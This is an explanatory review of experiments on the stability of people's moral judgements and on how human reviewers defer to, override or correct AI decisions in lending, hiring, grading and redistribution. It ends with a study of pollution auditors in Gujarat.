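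In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with many more people. They planned five sessions, described each patient by eight details, and showed the six repeated pairs twice per session. Of the 1,410 people who took part, they analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the pairs. Many of these people saw each pair only six or eight times, and with so few repetitions, answering by coin toss would give an average instability below 40%, so 20% is more than halfway from perfect stability to chance. Instability among the public could be higher if people who stay with a repetitive survey are more careful than those who drop out.

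### Why close calls are less stable

Both kidney studies use the same simple model of a choice. A person gives each patient points for each detail, adds them up, and tends to choose the patient with the higher total. If A leads B by *d* points, the probability of choosing A is:

P(choose A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

With no lead, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% with a lead of 1, 88% with a lead of 2 and 98% with a lead of 4. A person can therefore value everything the same way each day and still give different answers when the totals are close.

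To test this, Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's points from their choices and worked out how close each repeated pair should have seemed to them. In their second study, people tended to answer the divisive pairs more consistently when the two cases' estimated totals were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). This test could be circular, because someone who answers erratically will also seem to give fewer points to everything, which makes all their cases look close. To deal with this, the researchers rescaled every participant's points to the same overall size.

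The amount of information does not seem to cause the instability. One of the easy pairs differed in all five details, as the three divisive pairs did, and people's answers to it were 99% stable. Haste does not explain the instability either, since for the pair described above, participants took longer on average when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds) than when they gave it (9.1 seconds).

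Keswani and colleagues also found that people who took more details into account gave less stable answers. So a bank can more easily get consistent decisions from a reviewer who looks only at the number of missed payments than from one who also weighs the illness, the applicant's savings and her years as a customer. But the law gives applicants a reviewer partly so that someone will weigh these details.

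Some of the instability may be harmless from the decision-maker's point of view. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who considers two patients equally deserving can choose either one without any change in values, but that the result still matters to the patients. It also matters to a loan applicant whose file is a close call, and close calls are presumably the cases that most often need a human reviewer.

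### Changed minds and noise

A reviewer who reverses a decision may have reconsidered it, so it matters how much of the instability comes from changes of mind rather than noise.

Keswani and colleagues tried to distinguish noise from changing values by fitting a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session. They then used the models to predict which patient the person would choose in each of 10,000 new pairs. If a person's answers to the repeated pairs vary but the models from different sessions make similar predictions, the person is probably applying the same values with some noise. If the predictions differ, the person's values may have changed.

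Splitting participants at the median on answer stability and model stability produced four groups. The 147 people with stable answers and stable models tended to rely more and more on whichever detail they considered most important. The 49 with stable answers but less stable models did much the same. The 55 with unstable answers but stable models kept weighing many details in roughly the same way, so their inconsistency looks like noise. The remaining 153 were unstable on both measures and kept changing how much weight they gave each detail.

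Even these patterns are ambiguous. People who come to rely on one detail may have worked out what matters to them, or they may be tired of answering questions. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone can't show which is true, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well. Anyone who trains software on human decisions has to know whether to treat the later answers as corrections or as errors. One type of model made mistakes 16 percentage points more often when predicting the choices of the least stable group than those of the most stable group.

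Boerstler and colleagues modelled each person's choices separately for each session, then compared people with themselves and with each other. In their second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. Because the models are imperfect, the researchers also fitted them to choices made by a fixed rule, and these agreed 89% of the time. By this measure, people's agreement with themselves was about 9 points below that of a perfectly consistent decision-maker and about 7 points above their agreement with a stranger.

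*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) tested more directly whether people change their minds. The study gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to prevent five, for example by making a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it. About a week later they rated the same dilemmas with different names, and 241 of them rated them a third time a week after that.

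Between the first two rounds, 14% of answers crossed the midpoint of the scale, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The rate ranged from 8% in the dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20% in the one about someone who could redirect poisonous gas. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, so people were not just wavering around the midpoint. Slightly more than half of the participants reversed an answer, usually on only one or two dilemmas.

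Few of these reversals seem to have come from reflection. Only 16% of participants reported changing their mind about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and they accounted for about 19% of the reversals. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking barely predicted who would reverse. People who reversed an answer in the second round were also more likely than others to reverse it in the third, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take as a sign that the changes did not generally last.

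This last argument is weaker than it appears. If people chose between two answers at random, each with their own fixed probability, then on average half of those whose first two answers differed would return to their first answer in the third round. In the published figures, 12% of answers were reversed in the third round, and the odds of reversing were about five times higher for people who had already done so. These figures imply that roughly a third of that group went back. The estimate is crude, partly because the fivefold figure adjusts for differences between participants, but it is consistent with some lasting changes of mind among a good deal of random variation.

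Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong can't rule out that people's real moral judgements may be steadier than their answers to an online survey of unusual dilemmas about sharks. But the overall correlation between the first two rounds, 0.66, was similar to those that other researchers have found for questionnaires about everyday moral values, so the unusual dilemmas probably don't explain the changed answers. The participants in both kidney studies were also members of the public with no training in allocating organs.

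### Philosophers and the order of the cases

If expertise makes moral judgements steadier, moral philosophers' judgements should be among the steadiest. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested philosophers on standard pairs of cases from moral philosophy. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, he can stop it only by pushing a heavy man in front of it.

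Participants rated both actions, and the researchers varied which came first. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reports how many people gave the two actions the same rating:

| Group | Switching first | Pushing first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
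| Philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

Philosophers were at least as sensitive to the order of the cases as everybody else. The order matters because people judge switching more harshly after condemning pushing, but they condemn pushing fairly steadily, even after approving of switching. The wish to be consistent seems to cause part of the problem, since people adjust the second judgement to fit the first. A loan reviewer who starts the morning with a flagrant case of dishonesty might be harder on the next applicant for the same reason.

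*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a larger study of conditions under which expertise might reduce the effect of order. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases, with a median of 98 seconds instead of 49 for the first one, but the order influenced them just as much. It also influenced philosophers who said they were experts on the trolley problem or had held a stable opinion about it before the study. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two actions equally when switching came first and 56% when it came second.

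Wording had an even larger effect. Participants read about a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people, and chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one that had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Other participants read the same options in terms of deaths, so that the first programme meant 600 people would die. When the first case they saw described people being saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 79% when it described people dying. This 47-point gap implies that the wording would change the answers of about half of them or more.

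The philosophers may have had a reason for this. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording of the second case people saw should then have affected them in the same way, but their answers to it moved closer to an even split. They also doubt that experts on this effect would misread the numbers.

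General principles may be somewhat steadier than judgements of cases. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases affected how many philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which treats harming someone as a means to an end as worse than harming them as a side effect. With one order 62% endorsed it, and with the other 46% did. In the later study the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference small enough to be chance. If the later result is right, a bank might get steadier decisions by having its reviewers agree on a rule about illness before they see any applicants, though they would still have to apply it.

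Horvath and Wiegmann found slightly more evidence for expertise in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, which tested philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing. Laypeople answered a question about diverting a shark differently depending on whether it mentioned the swimmers saved or the fisherman killed, while philosophers showed no significant effect. But the disaster wording influenced both groups, and the overall difference between them was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann see a real advantage for philosophers in the shark case, but they did not correct for having tested several framings, so the result needs to be replicated.

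Some reported influences on moral judgement are probably not real. Psychologists once reported that foul smells and bitter drinks made people's moral judgements harsher. When Landy and Goodwin pooled published and unpublished experiments in 2015, they found that the effect was tiny at best and probably due to journals' preference for positive results. A bank therefore has more reason to worry about the order in which its reviewers see files than about unpleasant smells where they work.

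### Putting equivalent cases side by side

People may be inconsistent because they never see the two cases together. *Fallible but improvable*, which the conference programme ESPP (2026) attributes to Veronika Luptakova, Alex Voorhoeve and Matteo Galizzi, tested this in an experiment with 1,313 people. Participants first judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases and gave inconsistent answers to 62% of the pairs. They then judged all the cases again. One group saw each case on its own screen, another saw both cases of a pair together, and a third also saw their own earlier answers and had to say whether these were consistent.

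| Second round | Average inconsistency score, before and after | Average reduction | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases on separate screens | 5.11 → 3.68 | 23% | 38% |
| Cases side by side | 5.10 → 2.98 | 38% | 52% |
| Side by side, with prompt | 5.26 → 2.82 | 48% | 51% |

Scores run from 0 to 25. The reductions in the third column are averages of individual participants' reductions, so they differ slightly from the fall in the average scores. People became more consistent even when they just judged the cases a second time. Noise alone would not lower the scores, because it would make about as many pairs worse as better. Showing the cases together reduced inconsistency by a further 15 percentage points. The prompt made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.069), and participants who received it and those who only saw the cases together fully resolved about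 the same share of their inconsistent pairs.

Even with the cases side by side, people left a quarter of their inconsistent pairs unchanged and made another 7% more inconsistent. Some may have been careless, while others may have seen a moral difference that the researchers did not. Participants can also guess from the side-by-side layout what the researchers want, and may match their answers to please them.

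Someone who has judged one case fairly and the other unfairly can also resolve the conflict by making both judgements unfair. The trolley experiments suggest that this could easily happen, since people adjusted one judgement to match another with no sign that the one they matched was better. A bank that shows reviewers a comparable earlier file next to each new one should expect more uniform decisions, but if the earlier decision was too harsh, the new ones may be too. The bank would have to choose the comparison files carefully and check the old decisions before using them as a standard. Averaging several reviewers' judgements also reduces noise, and does not require a comparison file.

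People who notice an inconsistency do not always correct it. In *Fallible but improvable*, participants who openly recognised their inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some of them did nothing about it, and other participants reduced theirs without acknowledging it.

Experiments by Luptakova and colleagues showed that people recognise inconsistency better in others than in themselves, but the cause remains unclear. In the second experiment, the researchers made participants account for their judgements, which might help if people overlook their own inconsistency to protect their self-image, but it had no effect. Participants spent more time checking other people's answers than their own, which explained only a fraction of the difference. The researchers also tested whether people are quick to call others inconsistent because they can't see the reasoning behind others' answers,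 and found no support for that.

The finding is useful even without an explanation. According to LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025), the researchers conclude that people should ask others to scrutinise their moral views, rather than only trying to be more self-critical. For a bank, this would mean giving a reviewer's pairs of similar files to a colleague, who is more likely than the reviewer to notice that the reviewer considered one applicant's illness but not the other's.

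### Judges and their meal breaks

The most famous evidence that surroundings affect real decisions comes from parole hearings in Israel. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who took two meal breaks a day. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a break. Many readers concluded that hunger makes judges harsher.

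In the kidney studies, each participant saw the same case several times. A judge rules on a parole request once, so nobody knows what he would have decided about that prisoner at another hour. Comparing his early and late rulings is fair only if the cases he hears late in a session are as strong as those he hears early.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) argued that the order of cases, rather than the judges' hunger, explained why prisoners' success rate fell during a session. People involved in the hearings told them that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and usually left prisoners without a lawyer until last. Those prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer, so the success rate would fall during a session even if the judges had eaten all day. This can't be the whole explanation, because a drop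 from 35% to 15% is much smaller than the one Danziger and his colleagues found, from 65% to almost nothing. They also replied that the pattern remained after accounting for legal representation.

Glöckner (2016) showed with simulations that timing could produce a drop of similar size. Granting parole took about seven minutes on average and refusing it about five. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will fill the last few minutes with short ones, which are more often refusals.

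Even a judge who doesn't plan ahead can seem to grow harsher if researchers compare cases by their position in the session. If a session lasts an hour, a grant takes ten minutes and a refusal takes five, the judge can finish twelve cases only by refusing all of them, since a single grant would leave time for only eleven. Any case recorded as the twelfth in a session will therefore be a refusal, whether or not the judge is hungry.

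Hunger or fatigue may still have affected the judges, but we can't tell from the records how much. Ordering the hearings by lottery would make the comparison fairer, because prisoners with strong and weak cases would then be equally likely to come before or after lunch. Researchers would also have to compare cases by their scheduled time, not by how many the judge had already finished. A bank can test its reviewers more directly, because it controls the queue. It can shuffle the files and occasionally include a copy of one that the same reviewer decided a month earlier.

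## Experiments in which people review the decisions of machines

A loan reviewer usually knows how the software scored the applicant, or that it refused her, before he forms his own view. He may follow the software too readily, ignore it, or override it in favour of the people he prefers. Researchers have begun to test these possibilities by giving people a machine's advice or decision and recording what they do with it.

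### Choosing applicants with a fair or a discriminatory AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran with people who hire staff or work in banks. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. As a stand-in for a job, each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, and they solved 61 sums on average. Each also decided how much to repay on a loan of 100 points that an investment would turn into 300. They could repay nothing, but on average they repaid 108 points.

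The researchers then trained an AI to predict which applicants would do well at each task. It used their age, education, income, gender, nationality and an interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. This version strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. About half decided whom to hire and the rest whom to lend to. A group of 460 chose without an AI, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the discriminatory AI's grades. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Both groups could ignore the grades.

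Participants earned more if they chose applicants who did well. Someone who hired an applicant received 4 points for each sum the applicant had solved, minus a wage of 100 points. A lender received whatever the borrower repaid. Only one of the 12 choices counted, and 100 points were worth €4.30. Hiring someone who had solved 61 sums brought in 4 × 61 − 100 = 144 points, or about €6.19. Applicants also earned money if somebody chose them, so being rejected cost them money.

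Before the choices began, participants rated how important each detail was to them and said which type of applicant they favoured. The researchers scored each preference by multiplying its importance, from 0 to 3, by its direction, from −1 to 1. A participant who considered gender highly important and favoured men scored −3, while one who gave it low importance and favoured women scored 1. 51% of participants favoured men and 60% favoured Germans. The researchers then showed participants a table of their preferences, which may have encouraged some to stick to them.

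### Weak advice and nearly random choices

People who chose without an AI slightly favoured women. Estimates in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a fuller report on the same experiment, imply that they chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. Male participants also leaned towards women, although slightly more than half of all participants had said they favoured men.

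The applicants' details and their similarity to the participant explained only about 3% of the variation in these choices, and adding the participant's stated preferences raised this to about 4%. For example, a participant who picked the stronger-looking applicant in 60 pairs out of 100 would produce a figure of about 4%. Participants had almost no other information, so they were either choosing largely at random or following rules too complicated for the regression to detect. They earned no more than they would have by picking applicants at random.

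Participants with an AI paid little attention to it. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the largest difference in the experiment, they chose the better-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Participants followed the fair AI and the discriminatory one equally often, although the researchers had expected them to follow the fair one more.

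This cost the participants money. The table compares the applicants they chose with those the AI recommended.

| Participants | Average result of chosen applicants | Average result of recommended applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders with the discriminatory AI | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 points repaid |
| Lenders with the fair AI | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 points repaid |
| Recruiters with the discriminatory AI | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums |
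| Recruiters with the fair AI | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums |

Lenders would have earned an average of 43 cents more, and recruiters 84 cents more, by following the discriminatory AI. These estimates may be too high because the researchers trained the AI on the results of these same applicants and did not test it on new ones.

The AI's grades nevertheless influenced who was chosen. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. The discriminatory AI shifted choices towards men and Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude in the conference paper that it produced discrimination against women, and the summary of the fuller report gives the same conclusion. But its results section describes the same change as a reduction in discrimination against men, and calls the influence of the gender grades marginal. The discriminatory AI clearly moved choices in men's favour, but it is less clear how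 far past equality it moved them.

Participants rated the two AIs as about equally fair and accurate, even though the researchers had told each participant which one they had. People who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. A bank would therefore learn little by asking its reviewers how much the software influences them.

### Did people override the AI in order to discriminate?

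Even a fair AI could, in theory, help a prejudiced person discriminate. Suppose a recruiter hires a man over a woman unless she is at least 2 points better. The woman's true score is 7 and the man's is 6. Without help, the recruiter might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. An accurate AI would show him that she is only 1 point better, so he would hire the man. The AI's scores are fair to both applicants, but they remove the errors that sometimes protect the woman from his prejudice.

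The experiment found no sign of this. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount whether they had the fair AI, the discriminatory AI or no AI. The evidence that preferences mattered at all is also weaker for gender than for some other details. Across the three groups, people who said they favoured women were more likely to choose them, but a separate regression on the choices made without an AI detected no effect of matching a participant's preferred gender.

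Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to favour the candidates they preferred, and followed the discriminatory AI more often when it agreed with them. This suggests that people accepted the advice when it suited them and resisted it when it didn't, but the paper's regressions don't establish that.

Suppose an applicant starts with a 50% chance of success. The AI's recommendation raises that chance by 5 percentage points, and matching the participant's preferences raises it by 4, while conflicting with them lowers it by 4. An applicant the AI recommends then succeeds 59% of the time if the participant's preferences agree and 51% of the time if they conflict. Participants go against the AI more often when it conflicts with their preferences, but its advice has the same effect in both cases. They would have preferred the same applicants without an AI. To show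 that participants used advice selectively, the researchers needed to test whether a recommendation counted for less when it conflicted with a participant's preferences, and they report no such test.

They also attribute the low rate of agreement to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would lead to better decisions. Participants lost money by ignoring the AI, but none received the same advice from a person, so they might have ignored a colleague just as often. They may also not have thought the decision worth much effort. The fuller report states that overseers "readily accepted" advice that matched their biases, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement rate of 55% for even the strongest recommendations.

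The experiment also differs from loan review in that the AI gave grades before the participants made the decision, so they had nothing to reverse. A loan reviewer who overrides a refusal has to contradict an existing decision and may have to explain why.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the opposite of algorithm aversion. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which a faulty automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of the pilots followed the advice, although their instruments contradicted it. A quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

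Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which people fail to consult evidence that contradicts the machine, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A loan reviewer shows the weak form if they never open the medical letter, and the strong form if they read it, find it convincing and still uphold the refusal because they assume the software knows better.

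Researchers explain the bias in two ways. People may use the machine's answer to save the effort of looking for information, or they may trust the machine more than it deserves. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A bank could put the letter on the reviewer's screen, which would help if he is saving effort but would do little if he thinks the software is never wrong.

Weak automation bias is easy to confuse with willful ignorance, since either can lead a reviewer to leave a letter unopened. A willfully ignorant reviewer avoids the letter because he suspects it would oblige him to do something inconvenient. Jovchevski and colleagues also suggest that an error doesn't count as automation bias if an unreasonable workload caused it. A reviewer with three minutes for each file may trust the software no more than he should, but still have no time to check it.

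Agreement with a machine is by itself poor evidence of automation bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agree with the AI's recommendations. But a participant may agree because she would have reached the same decision alone. Researchers can get better evidence by showing people a recommendation that is clearly wrong, or by attributing the same recommendation to a person in one group and to an AI in another.

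Algorithm aversion, or reluctance to rely on an algorithm, often follows a mistake that people see the algorithm make. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which people avoided or overrode an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even though it still did better than people. A reviewer could therefore trust the software too much in his first month, then too little after it makes one embarrassing mistake.

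### Paying to change someone else's earnings

In *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions*, Paoli separates two reasons why people might distrust a machine's decision about fairness. They may be unsure how the machine reaches its decisions, which Paoli calls the black-box effect. Or they may dislike leaving such a decision to an algorithm even if they know all the relevant facts.

In the first of Paoli's two studies, workers did a task in pairs, and one of each pair received extra money, either for performing better or through luck. A spectator, either a person or an AI, decided whether and how to redistribute the earnings. A reviewer then saw the division and knew whether a person or an AI had made it, but not whether merit or luck had caused the original inequality. The reviewer could accept the division or pay a small fee to find out the cause and revise the division.

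*Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions - Study 2* (Paoli, 2026), the registration of the follow-up, reports that reviewers intervened 32.6% of the time. They were no more likely to overrule an AI than a person, and their beliefs about how the AI made its decisions did not affect whether they intervened. Paoli therefore found no evidence that reviewers distrusted the AI, either for being an AI or for how they believed it made decisions.

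The other two-thirds of decisions are harder to interpret. Some reviewers may have thought the division was probably fair, while others may have suspected it wasn't but kept their money. The fee covered both the information and the power to act on it, so the intervention rate can't show which one reviewers were unwilling to pay for.

Reviewers differed moderately in how often they intervened. The registration gives a correlation of 0.169 between decisions by the same reviewer. Given the average intervention rate, a reviewer who intervened in one case would intervene in another about 44% of the time, compared with 27% for a reviewer who had not intervened in the first. If this correlation were typical of a bank's staff, the bank couldn't simply divide them into those who intervene and those who don't.

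Paoli's second study removes the uncertainty by showing reviewers whether merit or luck caused the inequality. In each pair of workers, one receives an extra $4. A spectator either keeps this division or gives each worker $2, and a reviewer can pay 30 cents to switch to the other division. Paoli registered the study in August 2026 and planned to collect the data by 12 September, but no results have appeared yet.

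Three hundred Americans each make two decisions as spectators and then eight as reviewers. They review each combination of division and cause twice, once when a person has made the division and once when an AI has. Because the two cases are otherwise identical, a reviewer who pays to correct only the AI is treating the two deciders differently.

The choices are simple enough to predict what someone with a settled fairness ideal should do if 30 cents is not too much to pay:

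| Cause of inequality and division under review | Egalitarian | Meritocratic | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit, $4 and $0 | Change | Accept | Accept |
| Merit, $2 and $2 | Accept | Change | Change |
| Luck, $4 and $0 | Change | Change | Accept |
| Luck, $2 and $2 | Accept | Accept | Change |

The egalitarian changes both unequal divisions, because he wants equal shares whatever caused the inequality. Each type of reviewer would change two of the four divisions, so reviewers who always enforced their ideal would intervene half the time. A lower rate would suggest that some decided that enforcing it was not worth the fee.

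Paoli will classify each person's ideal from the two decisions they make as a spectator, when changing the division costs them nothing, and compare it with what they will pay for. But with only two such decisions per person, a careless answer could put someone in the wrong category, and an apparent failure to pay for fairness might just be noise. The fee is also small, averaging 3 cents per intervention if it applies only to the one decision in ten that counts. Paoli calculates that the study can reliably detect only differences of about 5 percentage points or more between human and AI deciders.

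### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

People may treat humans and machines alike when dividing money, but not when judging work that requires expertise. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an algorithm had.

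The mark was always 5, and it was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved 2. A list showed which answers were correct, so teachers could work out the proper mark by counting. Goulas and colleagues measured the gap between the mark each teacher gave and the one the student deserved, which was 3 points if the teacher left the 5 unchanged.

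For harsh marks, the average gap was 1.386 points when the mark supposedly came from a colleague and 1.586 when it supposedly came from an algorithm, a difference of 0.20 points, or 14%. Goulas and colleagues report a larger effect from a regression, 0.302 points, or 22%. For lenient marks, they found no statistically significant difference between the two labels.

Teachers corrected an unfairly low mark less if they thought a machine had given it. This is worrying for loan applicants, since those who ask for a review are usually the ones the software has treated harshly. The effect was statistically significant for harsh marks but not for lenient ones, which doesn't by itself prove that the two effects differ. The claim that the direction of the error matters is therefore less certain than the result for harsh marks.

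Automation also accounts for only a small part of the gap. Teachers left a gap of nearly 1.4 points when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, more than four-fifths of the gap they left for the algorithm. Most of the gap seems to arise because teachers saw a mark before choosing their own, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Some teachers may also have thought the five answers did not deserve equal weight. A bank could reduce anchoring by asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the software's decision.

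Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect for harsh marks to teachers' belief that the algorithm was able and responsible. This is hard to reconcile with their report that teachers rated the algorithm less favourably than the colleague for both harsh and lenient marks. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to justify their choice.

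The teachers who deferred most to the algorithm were younger, highly educated and confident with technology, which are traits a bank might well look for in people who oversee its software.

### Feeling responsible with only one option

Reviewers may care less about a mistake if the software leaves them little to decide. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how restricting people's options affects their sense of responsibility. They analysed data from 274 people who watched ten videos of a delivery drone getting into trouble. After each video, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI had left six, four, two or one of the actions available, depending on the group.

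The AI left the correct action available in each of the first nine rounds. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced a failure. Participants then rated their own responsibility, the AI's and the developer's on seven-point scales.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. The other three groups did not differ significantly from each other. Faas and colleagues conclude that how responsible people held the AI and the developer did not depend on the number of options. However, their detailed results show that people with one option and people with six differed significantly in how responsible they held the AI.

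People with one option reasonably felt less responsible, since they could only accept it or do nothing. People with two options felt as responsible as those with six, which is more surprising because neither group could have prevented the final crash. A second option may be enough to make people feel responsible for a result they can't change. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering pseudo-choices, which leave the overseer with the blame but no real control.

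Participants could always reject the AI's options but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Rejecting them would not have saved the drone, so the low rate is weak evidence of how often a loan reviewer would use an override that worked. A bank that gives its reviewers "confirm" and "override" buttons has human oversight in form, but the override is a pseudo-choice if it requires a manager's approval that never comes.

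The restriction also improved performance, but only for people with one option, who made better decisions than everyone else. That result depends on the AI having been right until the last round. If the AI had sometimes removed the correct action, participants with one option could not have chosen it.

The study measured only how people felt after a simulated crash with no real consequences. It did not test whether people who feel less responsible check the machine less carefully. If they do, a system that narrows a reviewer's options could make the reviewer more like the participants who set a machine's goal and left the method to it.

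### Which reviewers had something to gain

These experiments differ in what a decision could earn or cost the person making it, and so in how much they can show about self-serving review:

| Experiment | Effect of the decision on the reviewer's own money |
|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Higher pay for choosing an applicant who did well |
| Paoli, both studies | A small fee for changing the division |
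| Goulas and colleagues | None; a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey |
| Faas and colleagues | No reported payment that depended on the decision |

The Joint Research Centre's participants had the clearest stake in their decisions. Following the AI that discriminated would have earned them more than their own choices did, so a lender who cared only about money had a reason to follow it. Participants mostly didn't, but they received no feedback on their choices and may not have realised how much the advice was worth. They all had the same kind of incentive. Without a group on fixed pay, the researchers could not show whether the money changed anyone's view of which applicant deserved to be chosen.

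Gaudeul and colleagues' follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest a different source of partiality, loyalty to their employer. The professionals saw their role as representing the employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. When its interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the employer first. These are the accounts of only a few volunteers, but they fit the experiment in which forensic experts leaned towards the side that had supposedly hired them.

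Paoli's reviewers gained nothing from either division, so they were close to spectators. The fee they faced for intervening is a fairness cost, and the intervention rate shows how often they would pay it. To detect self-serving judgement, Paoli would also have to ask reviewers what they considered fair, and compare those who faced a fee with others who could intervene for free.

The teachers and the drone overseers had no financial reason to leave an error alone. Their results are evidence about deference and felt responsibility, but not about how a reviewer behaves when correcting the machine would cost him a bonus. A bank could test this by randomly assigning reviewers to two groups and giving both the same refusals, some plainly wrong. It would pay one group a flat rate and the other a bonus for each refusal upheld. If the bonus group upheld more of the wrong refusals and described them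 as fair, the bonus would have affected its judgement as well as its decisions.

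## Reviewers at work in audits, courts, child welfare and insurance

Economists have run an experiment much like this on working pollution auditors, although no algorithm was involved. In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring heavily polluting factories to have outside firms measure their emissions and report the results to the state's pollution regulator. When the experiment began, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

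### Auditors chosen by the plants they inspect

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that audit teams needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, had to renew their certification every two years, and could audit a plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, less than a proper audit usually cost. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At these prices, many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

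The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

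Near the end, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, the old system's auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously often just below the limit. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of it:

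| System | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, central pay and checks | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported legal levels about 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. The new system reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Plants under the new system then polluted less, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator began requiring random assignment in 2015.

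In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution when the plant wasn't paying it, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors. Higher pay alone doesn't explain the difference either, because auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit on average under the new system, but actually taking the measurements cost them about 26,000.

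Because the researchers introduced the changes together, nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor business even with some checks. If nobody checked the audits, a plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor. A bank that pays its reviewers a flat salary but never checks their decisions would therefore copy only part of what worked.

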